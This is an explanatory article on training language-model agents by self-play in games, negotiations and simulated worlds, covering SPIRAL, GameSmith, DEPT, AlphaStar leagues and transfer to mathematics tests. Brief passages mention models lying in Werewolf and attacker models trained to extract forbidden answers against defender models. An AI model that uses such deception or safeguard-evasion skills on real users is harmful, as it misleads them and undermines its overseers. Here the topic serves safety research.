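# Training language-model agents in adversarial and open-ended multi-agent simulations

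## What are these environments, and why train language models in them?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. It becomes an agent when a second program carries out what it writes, such as a game move, a message or a computer command, and returns the result as text. In reinforcement learning (RL), developers let the agent act many times and adjust it so that actions that earned more reward than expected become more likely. The best-known applications train a single agent on a list of tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Some researchers instead place the agent among others, often copies of itself, in games, negotiations and simulated societies, and train it on what happens there.

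### One hand of poker

A three-card poker game that the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950 is enough to introduce the vocabulary. It is simple enough to solve completely, and *SPIRAL* (2025), by Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues, later used it to train a language model.

The deck has three cards, ranked King, Queen, Jack from high to low. Two players each put one chip, the ante, into the pot. The dealer gives each player one card, which only that player sees, and sets the third aside unseen. Player one may check, which adds nothing, or bet one chip. After a check, player two may also check or bet one chip. A player facing a bet must either fold and give up the pot, or call by adding one chip. If both players check, or if one calls, the player with the higher card wins the pot.

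| Betting | Winner | Winner's gain in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Check, check | Higher card | 1 |
| Check, bet, fold | Player two | 1 |
| Check, bet, call | Higher card | 2 |
| Bet, fold | Player one | 1 |
| Bet, call | Higher card | 2 |

With six possible deals and five courses of betting, there are thirty different hands. Suppose that player one holds the Queen and checks, and that a language model playing as player two holds the Jack. The environment, which is the program that runs the game, gives the model a short text called the observation: "Your card is the Jack. Your opponent has checked. You may check or bet." The observation leaves out the opponent's Queen, which is part of the state, the full situation including what the player cannot see. The model writes some reasoning and then its action, the word "bet". Player one folds, fearing that player two has the King. The environment gives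 a reward of +1 to player two and −1 to player one, which ends the episode that began with the deal. The policy is the rule that produced the bet. Here it is the language model with its current weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which assigns a probability to every possible action. Additional code, called the harness, writes the prompt and extracts the move from the model's answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness.

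The same arrangement has a standard mathematical form, the partially observable Markov decision process, which *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adopts for language-model agents. It consists of states s, actions a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a turns state s into s′, a reward R(s, a), a rule for what the agent can observe, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy π gives the probability π(aₜ | hₜ) of each action given the history hₜ, which is the agent's observations, actions and rewards so far. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over many episodes. In Kuhn poker every reward before the end is zero, so the return comes only from the chips won or lost.

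When there is a second player, P also depends on how that opponent plays. For example, what happens after player two bets depends on player one's strategy. If the opponent also learns, P changes during training, and a policy that was best against an earlier version of the opponent may lose to a later one.

The bet with the Jack was a bluff, and good play requires some bluffing. If player one holds the Queen and faces a bet, folding loses the one-chip ante, while calling wins two chips against a Jack and loses two against a King. Calling and folding therefore have the same average result when the bettor holds the Jack one time in four. Player two always bets the King. If player two also bets the Jack one time in three, Jacks make up a quarter of the bets player one faces with the Queen, so player one does equally well by calling or folding. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium when neither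 player can do better by changing policy alone. At the equilibrium of Kuhn poker, player two wins one eighteenth of a chip per hand on average.

### Adversarial, multi-agent, open-ended

"Adversarial", "multi-agent" and "open-ended" name separate properties, though the words often appear together. An environment is adversarial when an opponent gains what the learner loses, or when somebody chose the situations to make the learner fail. It is multi-agent when at least one other decision-maker acts in it. It is open-ended when it keeps producing situations that are new to the learner and that the learner can still master.

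Adversarial, multi-agent and open-ended are separate properties, and an environment can have some without the others. A tester's fixed list of prompts that fool chatbots is adversarial, but it contains no second agent and never grows. Simulated driving can be multi-agent without being adversarial. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Eugene Vinitsky on self-play for self-driving* (2025), Vinitsky, a professor at New York University, describes a driving simulator he worked on with a team at Apple. Every car runs the same neural network and earns reward for reaching its own goals without a collision, on eight fixed maps, and no car profits from another's crash. A world that a program keeps extending with new terrain and tools can be open-ended even if only one agent explores it. Kuhn poker is adversarial and multi-agent but not open-ended, since its complete solution fits on an index card.

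### Four kinds of environment

*Two-player games* include chess, poker, and contests in which an attacker tries to get a forbidden answer out of a model and a defender tries to withhold it. In board and card games, the rules determine who won, so the reward is verifiable, meaning code can compute it without anyone's judgement.

In *games of conversation with hidden roles*, players act mainly by talking. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and know one another, while the villagers know only their own role. At night the werewolves remove a villager, and by day everyone talks and votes to expel a suspect. Code can still compute who won, but it is much harder to work out which of several hundred sentences led to the win.

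In *proposer and solver contests*, one agent writes tasks and another solves them. Amplify Partners' *Self play and autocurricula in the age of agents* quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, asking why one language model could not create ever harder problems for another. Such a contest needs a way to check answers without an answer key written in advance, and a reward that steers the proposer away from trivial or impossible tasks.

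*Persistent worlds with many inhabitants*, such as a simulated town or market, have no fixed end. Property, debts and reputations carry over from one day to the next. Their designers must decide what, if anything, to reward, and many reward nothing because they built the world to see what its inhabitants would do.

### Training a model and observing one

Researchers can run a finished model in any of these environments without training it there. The transcripts may look just like those from a training run, but they support different conclusions. If a finished model lies skilfully at Werewolf, its earlier training made that possible, because playing did not change its weights. To show that training in a game teaches lying, researchers must compare the same model before and after that training, preferably alongside a control model trained for as long on something else.

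An agent with memory can improve without any change to its model's weights. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, distinguish updates to the weights from updates to the scaffold, which is the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. They note that scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to reverse. For example, an agent that keeps a diary in a simulated town may bargain better in its second week than in its first, but the improvement is confined to that simulation and would disappear if the diary were deleted. A change in the weights stays with the model wherever developers use it next. This matters a good deal for safety, because a bad habit learned in the weights during a simulation could reappear when a customer uses the model.

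### Why developers want such environments

One reason to train language models in these environments is that written problems run out. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built poker and Diplomacy programs, recalls in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025) that colleagues there expected to hit a "data wall" before they ran short of computing power. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, gave the same reason in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said self-play, in which the other players are copies of the learner, attracted him because it offered a way to create models from computing power alone.

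Even a large set of problems becomes less useful as the model improves. Li and colleagues describe how a dataset of fixed difficulty fails to match a model whose skill is rising. Training on problems that are too hard becomes unstable or fails to converge, and training on easy ones soon stops improving the model. For example, group relative policy optimization, a common RL method, samples several answers to one problem and scores each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. If all eight answers in a group are right, each earns 1, the average is 1, and every deviation is zero, so the reward contributes nothing to the weight update. The same happens if all eight are wrong, so the model learns from a problem only while it solves it some of the time.

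An opponent that learns at the same pace tends to stay within that range, because evenly matched players each win about half their games. In Interconnects, Vinitsky describes a "ratchet effect" in which one agent's new skill forces the others to learn in turn. The result is an automatic curriculum, a sequence of tasks that gets harder without a person choosing them. This happened by accident in his simulator, where cars crashed constantly early in training and stopped where they crashed, so other cars learned to drive around the wrecks. Natasha Jaques, a reinforcement-learning researcher, applies the idea to safety in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. If an attacker and a defender train together, the defender patches each attack soon after the attacker finds it, and the attacker has to look for different ones.

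However, an even score does not prove that either player is improving, because two equally weak players also split their games. Vinitsky points out that the only way to test a poker program is to play it against another one, so the result depends on the opponent. Such experiments therefore need outside opponents or outside tests.

Simulation is also more practical, since an agent can fail ten thousand simulated negotiations without anyone losing a contract. Li and colleagues list the costs, dangers and privacy problems of letting agents learn in the real world, and add that real situations do not repeat exactly.

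Developers hope to train several abilities in these environments. Even Kuhn poker requires reasoning under uncertainty and guessing what the opponent believes, and longer games also require planning. Werewolf and trading games exercise negotiation and reading others' intentions. Shared projects in a persistent world require coordination and holding on to a goal through hundreds of steps. Brown once held that a program must represent other agents explicitly, but he now expects sufficiently capable models to develop an understanding of other minds by themselves as they grow. However, the May 2026 survey by Li and colleagues finds existing environments poorly suited to multi-agent settings.

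### From backgammon to StarCraft

Self-play is much older than language models. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro at IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing itself and came close to the best human players. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go and learned to beat the strongest programs in all three. In 2019 OpenAI Five, a team of five agents with the equivalent of thousands of years of practice, defeated the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2. That same year DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II. It first imitated human games, then trained against an opponent pool, a stored set of earlier and specialised versions of itself. Vinitsky calls self-play perhaps the only known way to build superhuman agents.

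All of these games have exact rules, so a program can check every move and nobody needs to interpret the result. They have a clear winner, which defines what it means to play better. They also take so little computation to simulate that researchers can run millions of games. Language-model training often lacks at least one of these advantages. Nobody can write a rule that decides which of two business plans is better, and one long conversation among eight language models takes far more computation than a game of backgammon.

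The driving simulator shows that self-play can work without a winner, though it needed some hand-made rewards. Vinitsky says there is no abstract standard of good driving to optimise, so the team rewarded cars for arriving without a collision and added small rewards for behaviour such as keeping in lane. They varied the weight of these rewards from car to car, so that patient drivers had to cope with reckless ones. Vinitsky says this produced human-level driving without any human data, but he cautions that the test took place in simulation, where the means of measuring human-level driving are limited. He also thinks that laws and road customs make driving a more constrained problem than it looks, which leaves open how far the result extends to free conversation.

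### The dispute over language models

Brown explains the case for self-play before he criticises it. AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, learned from human games and then gained strength from extensive search during play. Its successors became superhuman by playing against themselves. Language models have gone through something like the first two stages, first training on internet text and then learning to reason at length before answering. Brown says it is tempting to expect that self-play will make them superhuman too.

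Brown's objection concerns what self-play converges to. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it leads to a minimax policy, one that no opponent can beat on average. For player two in Kuhn poker, such a policy includes bluffing with one Jack in three, and it wins at least an eighteenth of a chip per hand on average against anybody. But against someone who calls every bet, each bluff loses an extra chip, and a more observant player would stop bluffing. Brown argues that such a defensive policy is no longer useful outside two-player zero-sum games, and that the same kind of self-play in mathematics would end in "really weird behavior". *Lecture 06* (2025), a listener's notes on a talk he gave at Berkeley that October, records the blunter view that intuitions about self-play are overfit to Go and chess. If anything, Brown overstates how well self-play works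 in two-player zero-sum games when he calls convergence guaranteed. The proofs cover particular learning algorithms, and often apply to the average of all the policies reached during training rather than the final one. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that trains only against its latest self can cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever.

Sutskever instead complained to Patel that competitive self-play, as researchers practised it in the past, is "too narrow" and good only for negotiation, conflict, some social skills and strategy. Amplify Partners quotes Karpathy as saying that "there's no equivalent of self-play in LLMs". This fairly describes how the large public models came about, but if he meant that nobody had tried self-play, *SPIRAL* is a small-scale counterexample.

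Brown and Sutskever both still see promise in multi-agent training. Brown compares present AI systems to cavemen, whose brains matched ours but who built no semiconductors. He says the difference came from billions of people cooperating and competing over thousands of years, and that billions of AI agents might build their own civilization in a similar way. No experiment yet supports this analogy, and it relies on cooperation as much as competition, so it falls outside the two-player games where the theory is strongest. Sutskever sees self-play continuing in other forms, such as debate between models or a setup where a verifier has an incentive to find mistakes in a prover's work. He also expects competition to produce variety, since an agent that sees its rivals all taking one approach has reason to try another.

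Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether skills learned in a narrow contest transfer to other tasks. If training on poker improves a model only at poker and similar games, Sutskever's short list is about right, and developers would have to build a separate environment for each ability they want.

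## How does a language model learn by playing against itself?

Self-play can teach a language model useful skills only if the model first gets better at the games, and it can fail to improve in several ways. In *SPIRAL*, Liu and colleagues apply self-play to three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources that each values differently.

### One round of training

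The program picks one of the games, and one model plays both sides with the same weights. After the environment applies each move, the program prompts the model again as the other player. Each prompt specifies which player the model is, so it can learn different strategies for moving first and moving second.

The model receives no reward until the game ends. The winning side then gets +1 and the losing side −1, whatever the margin, and a draw gives both 0. Each game with a winner therefore provides one example of winning play and one of losing play, both by the same model.

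After collecting a batch of 128 samples, the program computes a policy gradient, which is the small change to the weights that would raise the expected reward most steeply:

∇J = E[ Σₚ Σₜ Aₚ · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ, p, G) ]

J is the expected return, and ∇ (the gradient) lists how strongly each weight affects the quantity after it. E is an average over games and episodes, which the program estimates from the batch. The first sum runs over the two seats, p = 0 and p = 1, and the second over the turns t on which that seat moved. G is the game, sₜ is the position on turn t, and yₜ is the model's whole response on that turn, including the reasoning. The policy π gives the probability of that response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Aₚ is the advantage, the reward that seat p received minus its expected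 reward.

The update makes every response from that seat slightly more likely in the same situation if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. When a bluff with the Jack succeeds, both the bluff and the reasoning that preceded it become more likely. All the moves a seat made in one game get the same credit, whether they were good or bad. The bad ones turn up more often in defeats than in victories, but only over many games.

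The two seats' returns always add up to zero, so no update could increase their total. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the update instead treats each seat in turn as the learner and the other seat's moves as part of the environment, then adds the two gradients. Liu and colleagues repeated the round 400 times, which took about 25 hours on eight H100 processors for a model with four billion weights.

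### A baseline for each seat

Raw rewards are a poor training signal when a game favours one seat. Suppose the first player at tic-tac-toe wins 60% of games and loses the other 40%. Its expected return is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2. Subtracting this baseline from the reward gives a win an advantage of 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 and a loss an advantage of −1 − 0.2 = −1.2. The second player's expected return is −0.2, so its wins earn +1.2 and its losses −0.8. A single baseline for both seats would change nothing here, because the average return over the two seats is always zero.

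Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running baseline for every combination of game and seat, six in all for their three games. They call this role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE). After each game the program updates the baseline b with the new return R:

b ← 0.95 b + 0.05 R

The latest result counts for 5% of the baseline, and older results gradually fade. The published algorithm makes this update just before it subtracts the baseline. In the example, a win moves b from 0.2 to 0.24, so its advantage is +0.76, not +0.8. Every advantage shrinks by 5%, so their proportions do not change.

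Subtracting a baseline does not change the average direction of the update. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so an equal push on all of them cancels out. But a batch contains only a few of the possible responses. Without a baseline, responses from the favoured seat would on average gain probability just because they were in the batch, which makes each update noisier.

### When the reasoning disappears

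The extra noise can ruin the training. When Liu and colleagues ran the same loop without RAE, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters per response to almost none, until it answered with little more than the word "bet". They call this "thinking collapse". With RAE, responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

The paper is inconsistent about when the collapse happens. According to the introduction, models abandon reasoning after 200 steps, but the results section puts the collapse within 100 policy iterations. An appendix puts the accompanying fall in mathematics scores, from 35% to 12%, at around step 150. These figures could mark different stages of one decline, but none is reliable as a precise threshold for reproducing the result.

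Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the variance of the gradient, and their comparison supports this, since removing RAE triggered it. The comparison does not explain why noise should shorten answers in particular. One plausible reason is that the reward depends only on the moves. A terse response gets the same reward as a reasoned one that picks the same move, so once random updates have shortened the reasoning, nothing in the reward restores it.

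### Games written by a model

Self-play removes the need for written problems, but someone still has to write the games, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. Li, Zhang and colleagues built GameSmith, a system in which language models write the games as well. Mistakes in these games matter more than ordinary bugs because the game's code determines the rewards, so code that picks the wrong winner will train the model to lose.

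GameSmith guards against this with templates. A template is a working game program with a few gaps. The fixed part deals the cards, controls what each player sees and assigns rewards that add up to zero. The model that writes the game may fill only the gaps, such as the rules for which moves are legal and who has won. Each of SPIRAL's three games has its own template: placing marks on a grid, betting followed by a showdown, and trading resources. In one of the new betting games, Modular Sum Showdown, players add up the ranks of their cards and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If that number is 5, a hand of 4 and 3 scores 2 and loses to a hand of 1 and 3, which scores 4.

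A designer model writes the rules in ordinary language, and an engineer model turns them into code. Automatic tests then replay pairs of games from the same random starting point and compare them. One test swaps the opponent's hidden cards and checks that the first player's view stays the same until the showdown. Another has simple bots play the game. This test is needed because an early negotiation game passed all the others even though no trade could benefit both sides, so sensible players would have drawn every time.

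None of these tests can show that the code implements the game the designer described. To check this, GameSmith has two models from different families program the same rules. GPT-5 writes the first version, and Qwen3-32B writes the second without seeing it. The system then plays the same moves in both versions from 60 starting points and rejects the game if any result differs.

To find out which faults the checks catch, the researchers made 30 faulty versions of the three original games, and together the checks rejected all 30. In three of these versions, the fault made the loser win. These three passed every replay test because the rewards still added up to zero and the games still ended normally, and only the comparison with the independent version caught the fault. In actual use, this comparison rejected one of the 42 games it examined, because of an ambiguity in the rules. It cannot catch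 a misreading that both models share. When the researchers read ten accepted games by hand, eight matched their descriptions exactly and two differed slightly. In one of those two, a rounding rule changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases.

From 80 proposals, 26 new games entered the collection. With changes of rules, size and notation, these and the three originals make 336 variants.

### A baseline that pools information across games

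With so many variants, a training run plays most of them only a few times, so RAE's running average for one variant and seat is based on a handful of games, some played by an older version of the model. GameSmith replaces this average with a corpus-regularised advantage baseline (CRAB), which also uses information from other games.

The system plays each selected variant five times in a training step. To judge one of these episodes, it takes the average return of the other four from the same seat. Four games are a small sample, so the system combines this average with a prior, a prediction based on the features of the variant. A linear model, fitted to the results of all earlier batches, gives a weight to each rule, each size and each seat, and adds them up. It can therefore make a prediction even for a combination that the model has never played. The baseline is

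b = (K · ȳ + κ · m) / (K + κ)

where K is the number of other episodes, ȳ is their average return and m is the prior. The pseudo-count κ is the number of episodes that the prior is worth, which GameSmith sets to 4. Suppose that the model won three of the other four episodes and lost one, an average of 0.5, and that the prior is 0.1. The baseline is then (4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1) / (4 + 4) = 0.3, so a win in the fifth episode counts +0.7 and a loss −1.3. With forty other episodes at the same average, the formula would give 0.46, because more evidence leaves less work for the prior.

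The researchers tested this by freezing a partly trained model and having it play 1,500 games, so that the true averages would not change while they compared the estimates. The mean squared error was 0.240 for the average of the other episodes, 0.129 for the prior and 0.096 for the combination.

CRAB also subtracts an estimate of how good the position was before each move. In a betting game, this estimate depends partly on how often the player's hand would beat a random one, so a win with a strong hand earns less credit than a win with a weak one. On the same games, CRAB led to somewhat higher reasoning scores than RAE for all four models in the study. RAE lacks both the pooling and the position estimate, so the comparison tests their combined effect. RAE was also unstable on the larger collection. Its scores peaked early, usually within 40 steps, and then fell well below their starting point.

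### Choosing an opponent

Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents to test whether an improving opponent matters. Training collapsed against a player that moved at random. Against two language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the learner improved at first and then levelled off, and it gained less on outside tests than it did from self-play.

| Training step | Win rate against Gemini after training against it | Win rate of the self-play model against itself 16 steps earlier |
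|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues take the rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that the learner was exploiting one opponent's habits and had stopped learning anything more general. These numbers don't establish that, because a learner whose general skill was improving would also win more often against a fixed opponent, and an even score in self-play does not prove progress.

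The tests against an outside opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, are better evidence. Self-play on all three games raised the smaller model's win rate from 17.5% to 54.3% at tic-tac-toe and from 21.5% to 53.9% at Kuhn poker. But a player choosing random moves won 24.5% of tic-tac-toe games and 31.3% of poker games, more than the model did before self-play, so part of the gain probably came from learning to play sensibly at all. An instruction-tuned model, trained to follow requests, reached 52.7% and 48.5% without this self-play.

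Self-play might help because the opponent is evenly matched or because it keeps improving. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) help to separate these explanations in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*. They had a model with seven billion weights play six games against opponents ranging from a random player to a strong search program. They collected the games before training, so no opponent improved during play. The model scored 57% against the random player (counting a draw as half a win), about 50% against itself and 5% against the strongest search program.

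Training on games against itself helped the model most. In lopsided games, the stronger side kept winning in the same few ways, while evenly matched games had more varied moves and a better balance of good and bad ones. Duplicating examples from games against the weakest search program to match the number from self-play made the results worse. An even match seems to help even when the opponent doesn't improve. In some hidden-role games, though, training only one seat has worked better than self-play.

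### Going in circles

A model can keep beating its previous version without getting better at the game overall. If it switches from rock to paper to scissors and then back to rock, each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is no better than the first. DeepMind's researchers, quoted by the news site Inverse, describe such an agent as "chasing its tail".

One way to prevent this cycling is fictitious self-play, which trains the learner against a mixture of all its earlier versions. If those versions played rock and then paper, a learner that faced only the latest one would switch to scissors. Against an equal mixture of rock and paper, scissors averages 0 because it wins half its games and loses half, while paper averages +0.5 because it beats rock and ties with paper. So the learner stays with paper. As paper's share of the mixture grows, scissors eventually becomes the best move,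 and later rock does. Over time the three moves approach equal shares, against which no move does better than any other.

StarCraft II presents the same problem on a much larger scale, since every type of unit beats some types and loses to others. DeepMind (2019) trained AlphaStar in what it called a league. The main agents, which would become the final player, trained against themselves and against a stored pool of all the league's agents. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), the league favoured opponents that often beat the learner, so little training time went on those the learner had already mastered.

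A pool of past versions contains only strategies that the agent has already tried, so DeepMind added exploiters to AlphaStar's training, which were agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. Main exploiters played only against the main agents, and league exploiters played against the whole pool. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a main exploiter joins the pool once it wins often enough or has trained for a set number of steps. It then resets to its initial weights and looks for another weakness, while the main agent never resets and must keep handling every strategy in the pool. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players.

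Training a league takes a lot of computation. *TStarBot-X* (2020) tried to rebuild AlphaStar's league with less computing power, but a single training period for the exploiters still took more than ten days. Exploiters trained for shorter periods were too weak to challenge the main agent, and they fell further behind it as training went on.

SPIRAL has no such pool, because the opponent is always the current model. Its comparison of the model with a version 16 steps older would not reveal a longer cycle, so the results against Gemini matter here too. Pools remain in use outside language models. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains against a league, against scripted players with deliberate flaws such as excessive aggression, and against its own past versions. Playing the flawed players teaches the agent to exploit weak opponents, which addresses Brown's complaint that a minimax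 policy takes little advantage of them.

The choice of opponents to keep also matters. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules in Pong and two chasing games, using evolutionary search and no language model. Choosing opponents by their tournament results gave stronger and more varied strategies than choosing them by how differently they behaved.

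### When every game ends the same way

A model learns nothing from even a well-matched opponent if the result never varies. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in three games of open conversation. In Don't Say It, each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. Negotiation is the trading game used in SPIRAL, but with its original five resources instead of two. In Two Dollar, players with secret instructions bargain over a sum of money. During training on Negotiation, the model's reward and game length grew normally, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell.

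Wang and colleagues measure the variety of results by what they call match entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

The three probabilities are those of a win, a draw and a loss. H is 1 when all three are equally common and 0 when one of them always happens. If 98% of games are draws and wins and losses make up 1% each, H is about 0.10. With standard self-play, H dropped close to zero after a short period of exploration. The researchers think this happens because free conversation allows so many strategies that the model settles on a mediocre one and rarely finds anything better.

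The baseline then cancels the reward completely, as it does for a mathematics problem that the model always solves. For example, if the first seat always wins, its baseline rises to +1, so another win has an advantage of 0.

Their remedy, dual-scale evolutionary policy training (DEPT), first detects the stall. It keeps two running baselines for each seat: a fast one, in which the newest result counts for 50%, and a slow one, in which it counts for 5%. While results are changing, the fast baseline moves away from the slow one, and when results stop changing, the two meet. The strength of the intervention, λ, ranges from 0 to 1:

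λ = (1 − tanh |b_fast − b_slow|) · √(1 − H)

The tanh function converts the gap between the baselines into a number from 0 to 1, so λ is large only when the gap is small and the results vary little.

DEPT then uses different baselines for common and rare results. For the most common result, it mixes the slow baseline with the highest value the fast baseline has ever reached. For other results, it mixes the slow baseline with the fast baseline's lowest value. λ is the weight given to these extremes. For example, if the extremes are +0.3 and −0.4, both baselines have settled at 0, and 98% of games are draws, then λ is about 0.95. A draw counts −0.28 instead of 0, a rare win +1.38 instead of +1, and a rare loss −0.62 instead of −1. The update thus pushes the model away from its usual play and towards whatever led to a different result.

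Wang and colleagues compared DEPT with four earlier methods, including the one used in SPIRAL. The table gives the average win rates of the four-billion-parameter model against GPT-5.1 and two small Gemini models.

| Game | Before training | SPIRAL's method | Best of the four earlier methods | DEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't Say It | 3.4% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 56.7% |
| Negotiation | 1.0% | 16.8% | 20.7% | 32.4% |
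| Two Dollar | 1.6% | 27.7% | 27.9% | 34.1% |

Draws do not count as wins, so a win rate of 34% does not necessarily mean that the model lost most of its games. In Negotiation, the earlier methods got worse during training. The researchers compared the final version of DEPT with the best intermediate version of each rival, which makes DEPT's lead more convincing. Removing either part of the stall detector, or the separate treatment of common and rare results, lowered the win rate. The researchers did not compare DEPT with an opponent pool like AlphaStar's, which might also have restored some variety.

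DEPT carries a risk that RAE and CRAB do not, because its baseline depends on how the game ended and so changes what the model learns to do as well as how noisy the updates are. Its detector also cannot distinguish a stall from a solved game. For example, two perfect tic-tac-toe players draw every time, so DEPT would push them towards worse play.

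## Do skills learned in games carry over to other tasks?

Winning at tic-tac-toe or three-card poker has little value in itself. Developers train language models on such games in the hope of transfer, which means that what a model learns in one environment affects how it performs on tasks not used for training. The closest task to the original is a larger version of the same game. Self-play training in *SPIRAL* raised the win rate of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion weights, from 5.5% to 27.3% in tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, although it had trained only on the usual three-by-three board. In Kuhn poker with five cards instead of three, its win rate rose from 21.9% to 50.1%.

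Results in unfamiliar games are harder to interpret. In Pig Dice, players roll for points and lose that turn's points if they roll a one. The model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 0.2% to 99.8%, and Liu and colleagues link this game to the reasoning about probability that poker requires. But a copy trained only on tic-tac-toe, which involves no chance, reached 97.6%, and so did an instruction-tuned model without this self-play. As in the training games, much of the gain probably came from learning to make sensible moves at all. Much of the dispute about transfer to mathematics is about whether the gains there have a similar explanation.

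### From three games to eight tests

Liu and colleagues trained their models on the three games for 400 steps, then gave them eight tests unrelated to games. Six are mathematics tests. The other two, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, are multiple-choice tests of science and other academic subjects. A "Base" model, unlike an "Instruct" model, has had little or no training in following requests. The last model in the table had already learned to reason at length before answering. The figures in the table are average percentages of correct answers.

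| Model | Before | After imitating 25,000 games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

For the imitation column, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played the three games against itself, and the smaller models were trained to reproduce 25,000 of its winning games. Self-play did better in every row. The smallest model still scored 39.7% after imitating 52,000 games, about as many samples as a self-play run uses. In three repetitions with different random seeds, self-play scored 44.5% and imitation 39.6%, each with a margin of about half a point, so luck in training does not explain the difference.

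A model's earlier training predicts its gain better than its starting score does. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the lowest starting average in the table but gained only 2.0 points, while the three base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5. The model that already reasoned at length gained 1.4.

The choice of games made less difference. Kuhn poker alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, which is nine tenths of the full gain, and adding tic-tac-toe to poker lowered the result to 41.3%. These averages give little support to Liu and colleagues' argument that different games teach complementary skills. The strategy of a three-card game also seems unlikely to help with olympiad problems. If anything transfers, it is more likely a general habit of working through a problem.

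A comparison with ordinary mathematics training supports the same conclusion. RL on 12,000 mathematics problems raised the same base model to 46.0%, only 1.5 points more than the games did. Training on both raised it to 46.5% when the games came first and 48.1% when the mathematics came first. If the two taught separate skills, most of their gains should add together and bring the model into the fifties. Gains do get harder as scores rise, but the small benefit of combining them suggests that both kinds of training mostly improve the same thing.

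To find out what that might be, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games of Kuhn poker and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model split the problem into cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It looked for recurring patterns in 35% of the games and 45% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, since few mathematics problems require them. One question required three dates in cosmic history, each rounded to the nearest power of ten. Early in training, the model did not separate the three parts and gave the present age of the universe as 14 billion years. By step 128 it answered each part under its own heading but still gave 13.8 billion, and by step 400 it gave 10 billion.

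Liu and colleagues describe these percentages as transfer rates, which is too strong. Splitting a problem into cases is ordinary mathematical practice, and the model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics before it played any games, so a similar frequency in games and mathematics does not show that the habit carried over from one to the other. To show that, the researchers would have to label the solutions of a control model trained for as long on something else. *Stratagem* (2026), which trains the same base model on three games, adds that a reward for winning cannot distinguish generally useful reasoning from game-specific rules like "King beats Queen".

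### What the teacher contributes

GameSmith, the system in which language models write the games, includes a control of this kind. Li and colleagues first trained their models to imitate a teacher model, Qwen3-32B, as it played the new games against itself, and then trained them by self-play. They tested the trained models on 13 benchmarks: five on mathematics, two on academic knowledge, three on logical deduction, and three that require the model to picture shapes or track positions.

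Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.5% before training, 62.5% after imitating a teacher's reasoning in games, and 64.9% after self-play. In a control run, a copy of the base model instead imitated the same teacher's solutions to problems in logic, spatial tracking and competition mathematics, with the same amount of text in the same format, and scored 60.8%. The total gain of 19.4 points can therefore be divided into 15.3 points from imitating the teacher's reasoning without games, 1.7 from using games as the material, and 2.4 from self-play.

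| Model | Teacher on non-game problems | Switching to games | Adding self-play | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +15.3 | +1.7 | +2.4 | +19.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | +13.7 | +3.1 | +2.8 | +19.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | +7.5 | +3.3 | +0.3 | +11.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | +10.6 | −5.8 | +0.9 | +5.7 |

For the smallest model, imitating the teacher on non-game problems accounted for 79% of the total, the games for 9%, and self-play for 12%. For Mistral-Nemo, games were much worse than the alternative.

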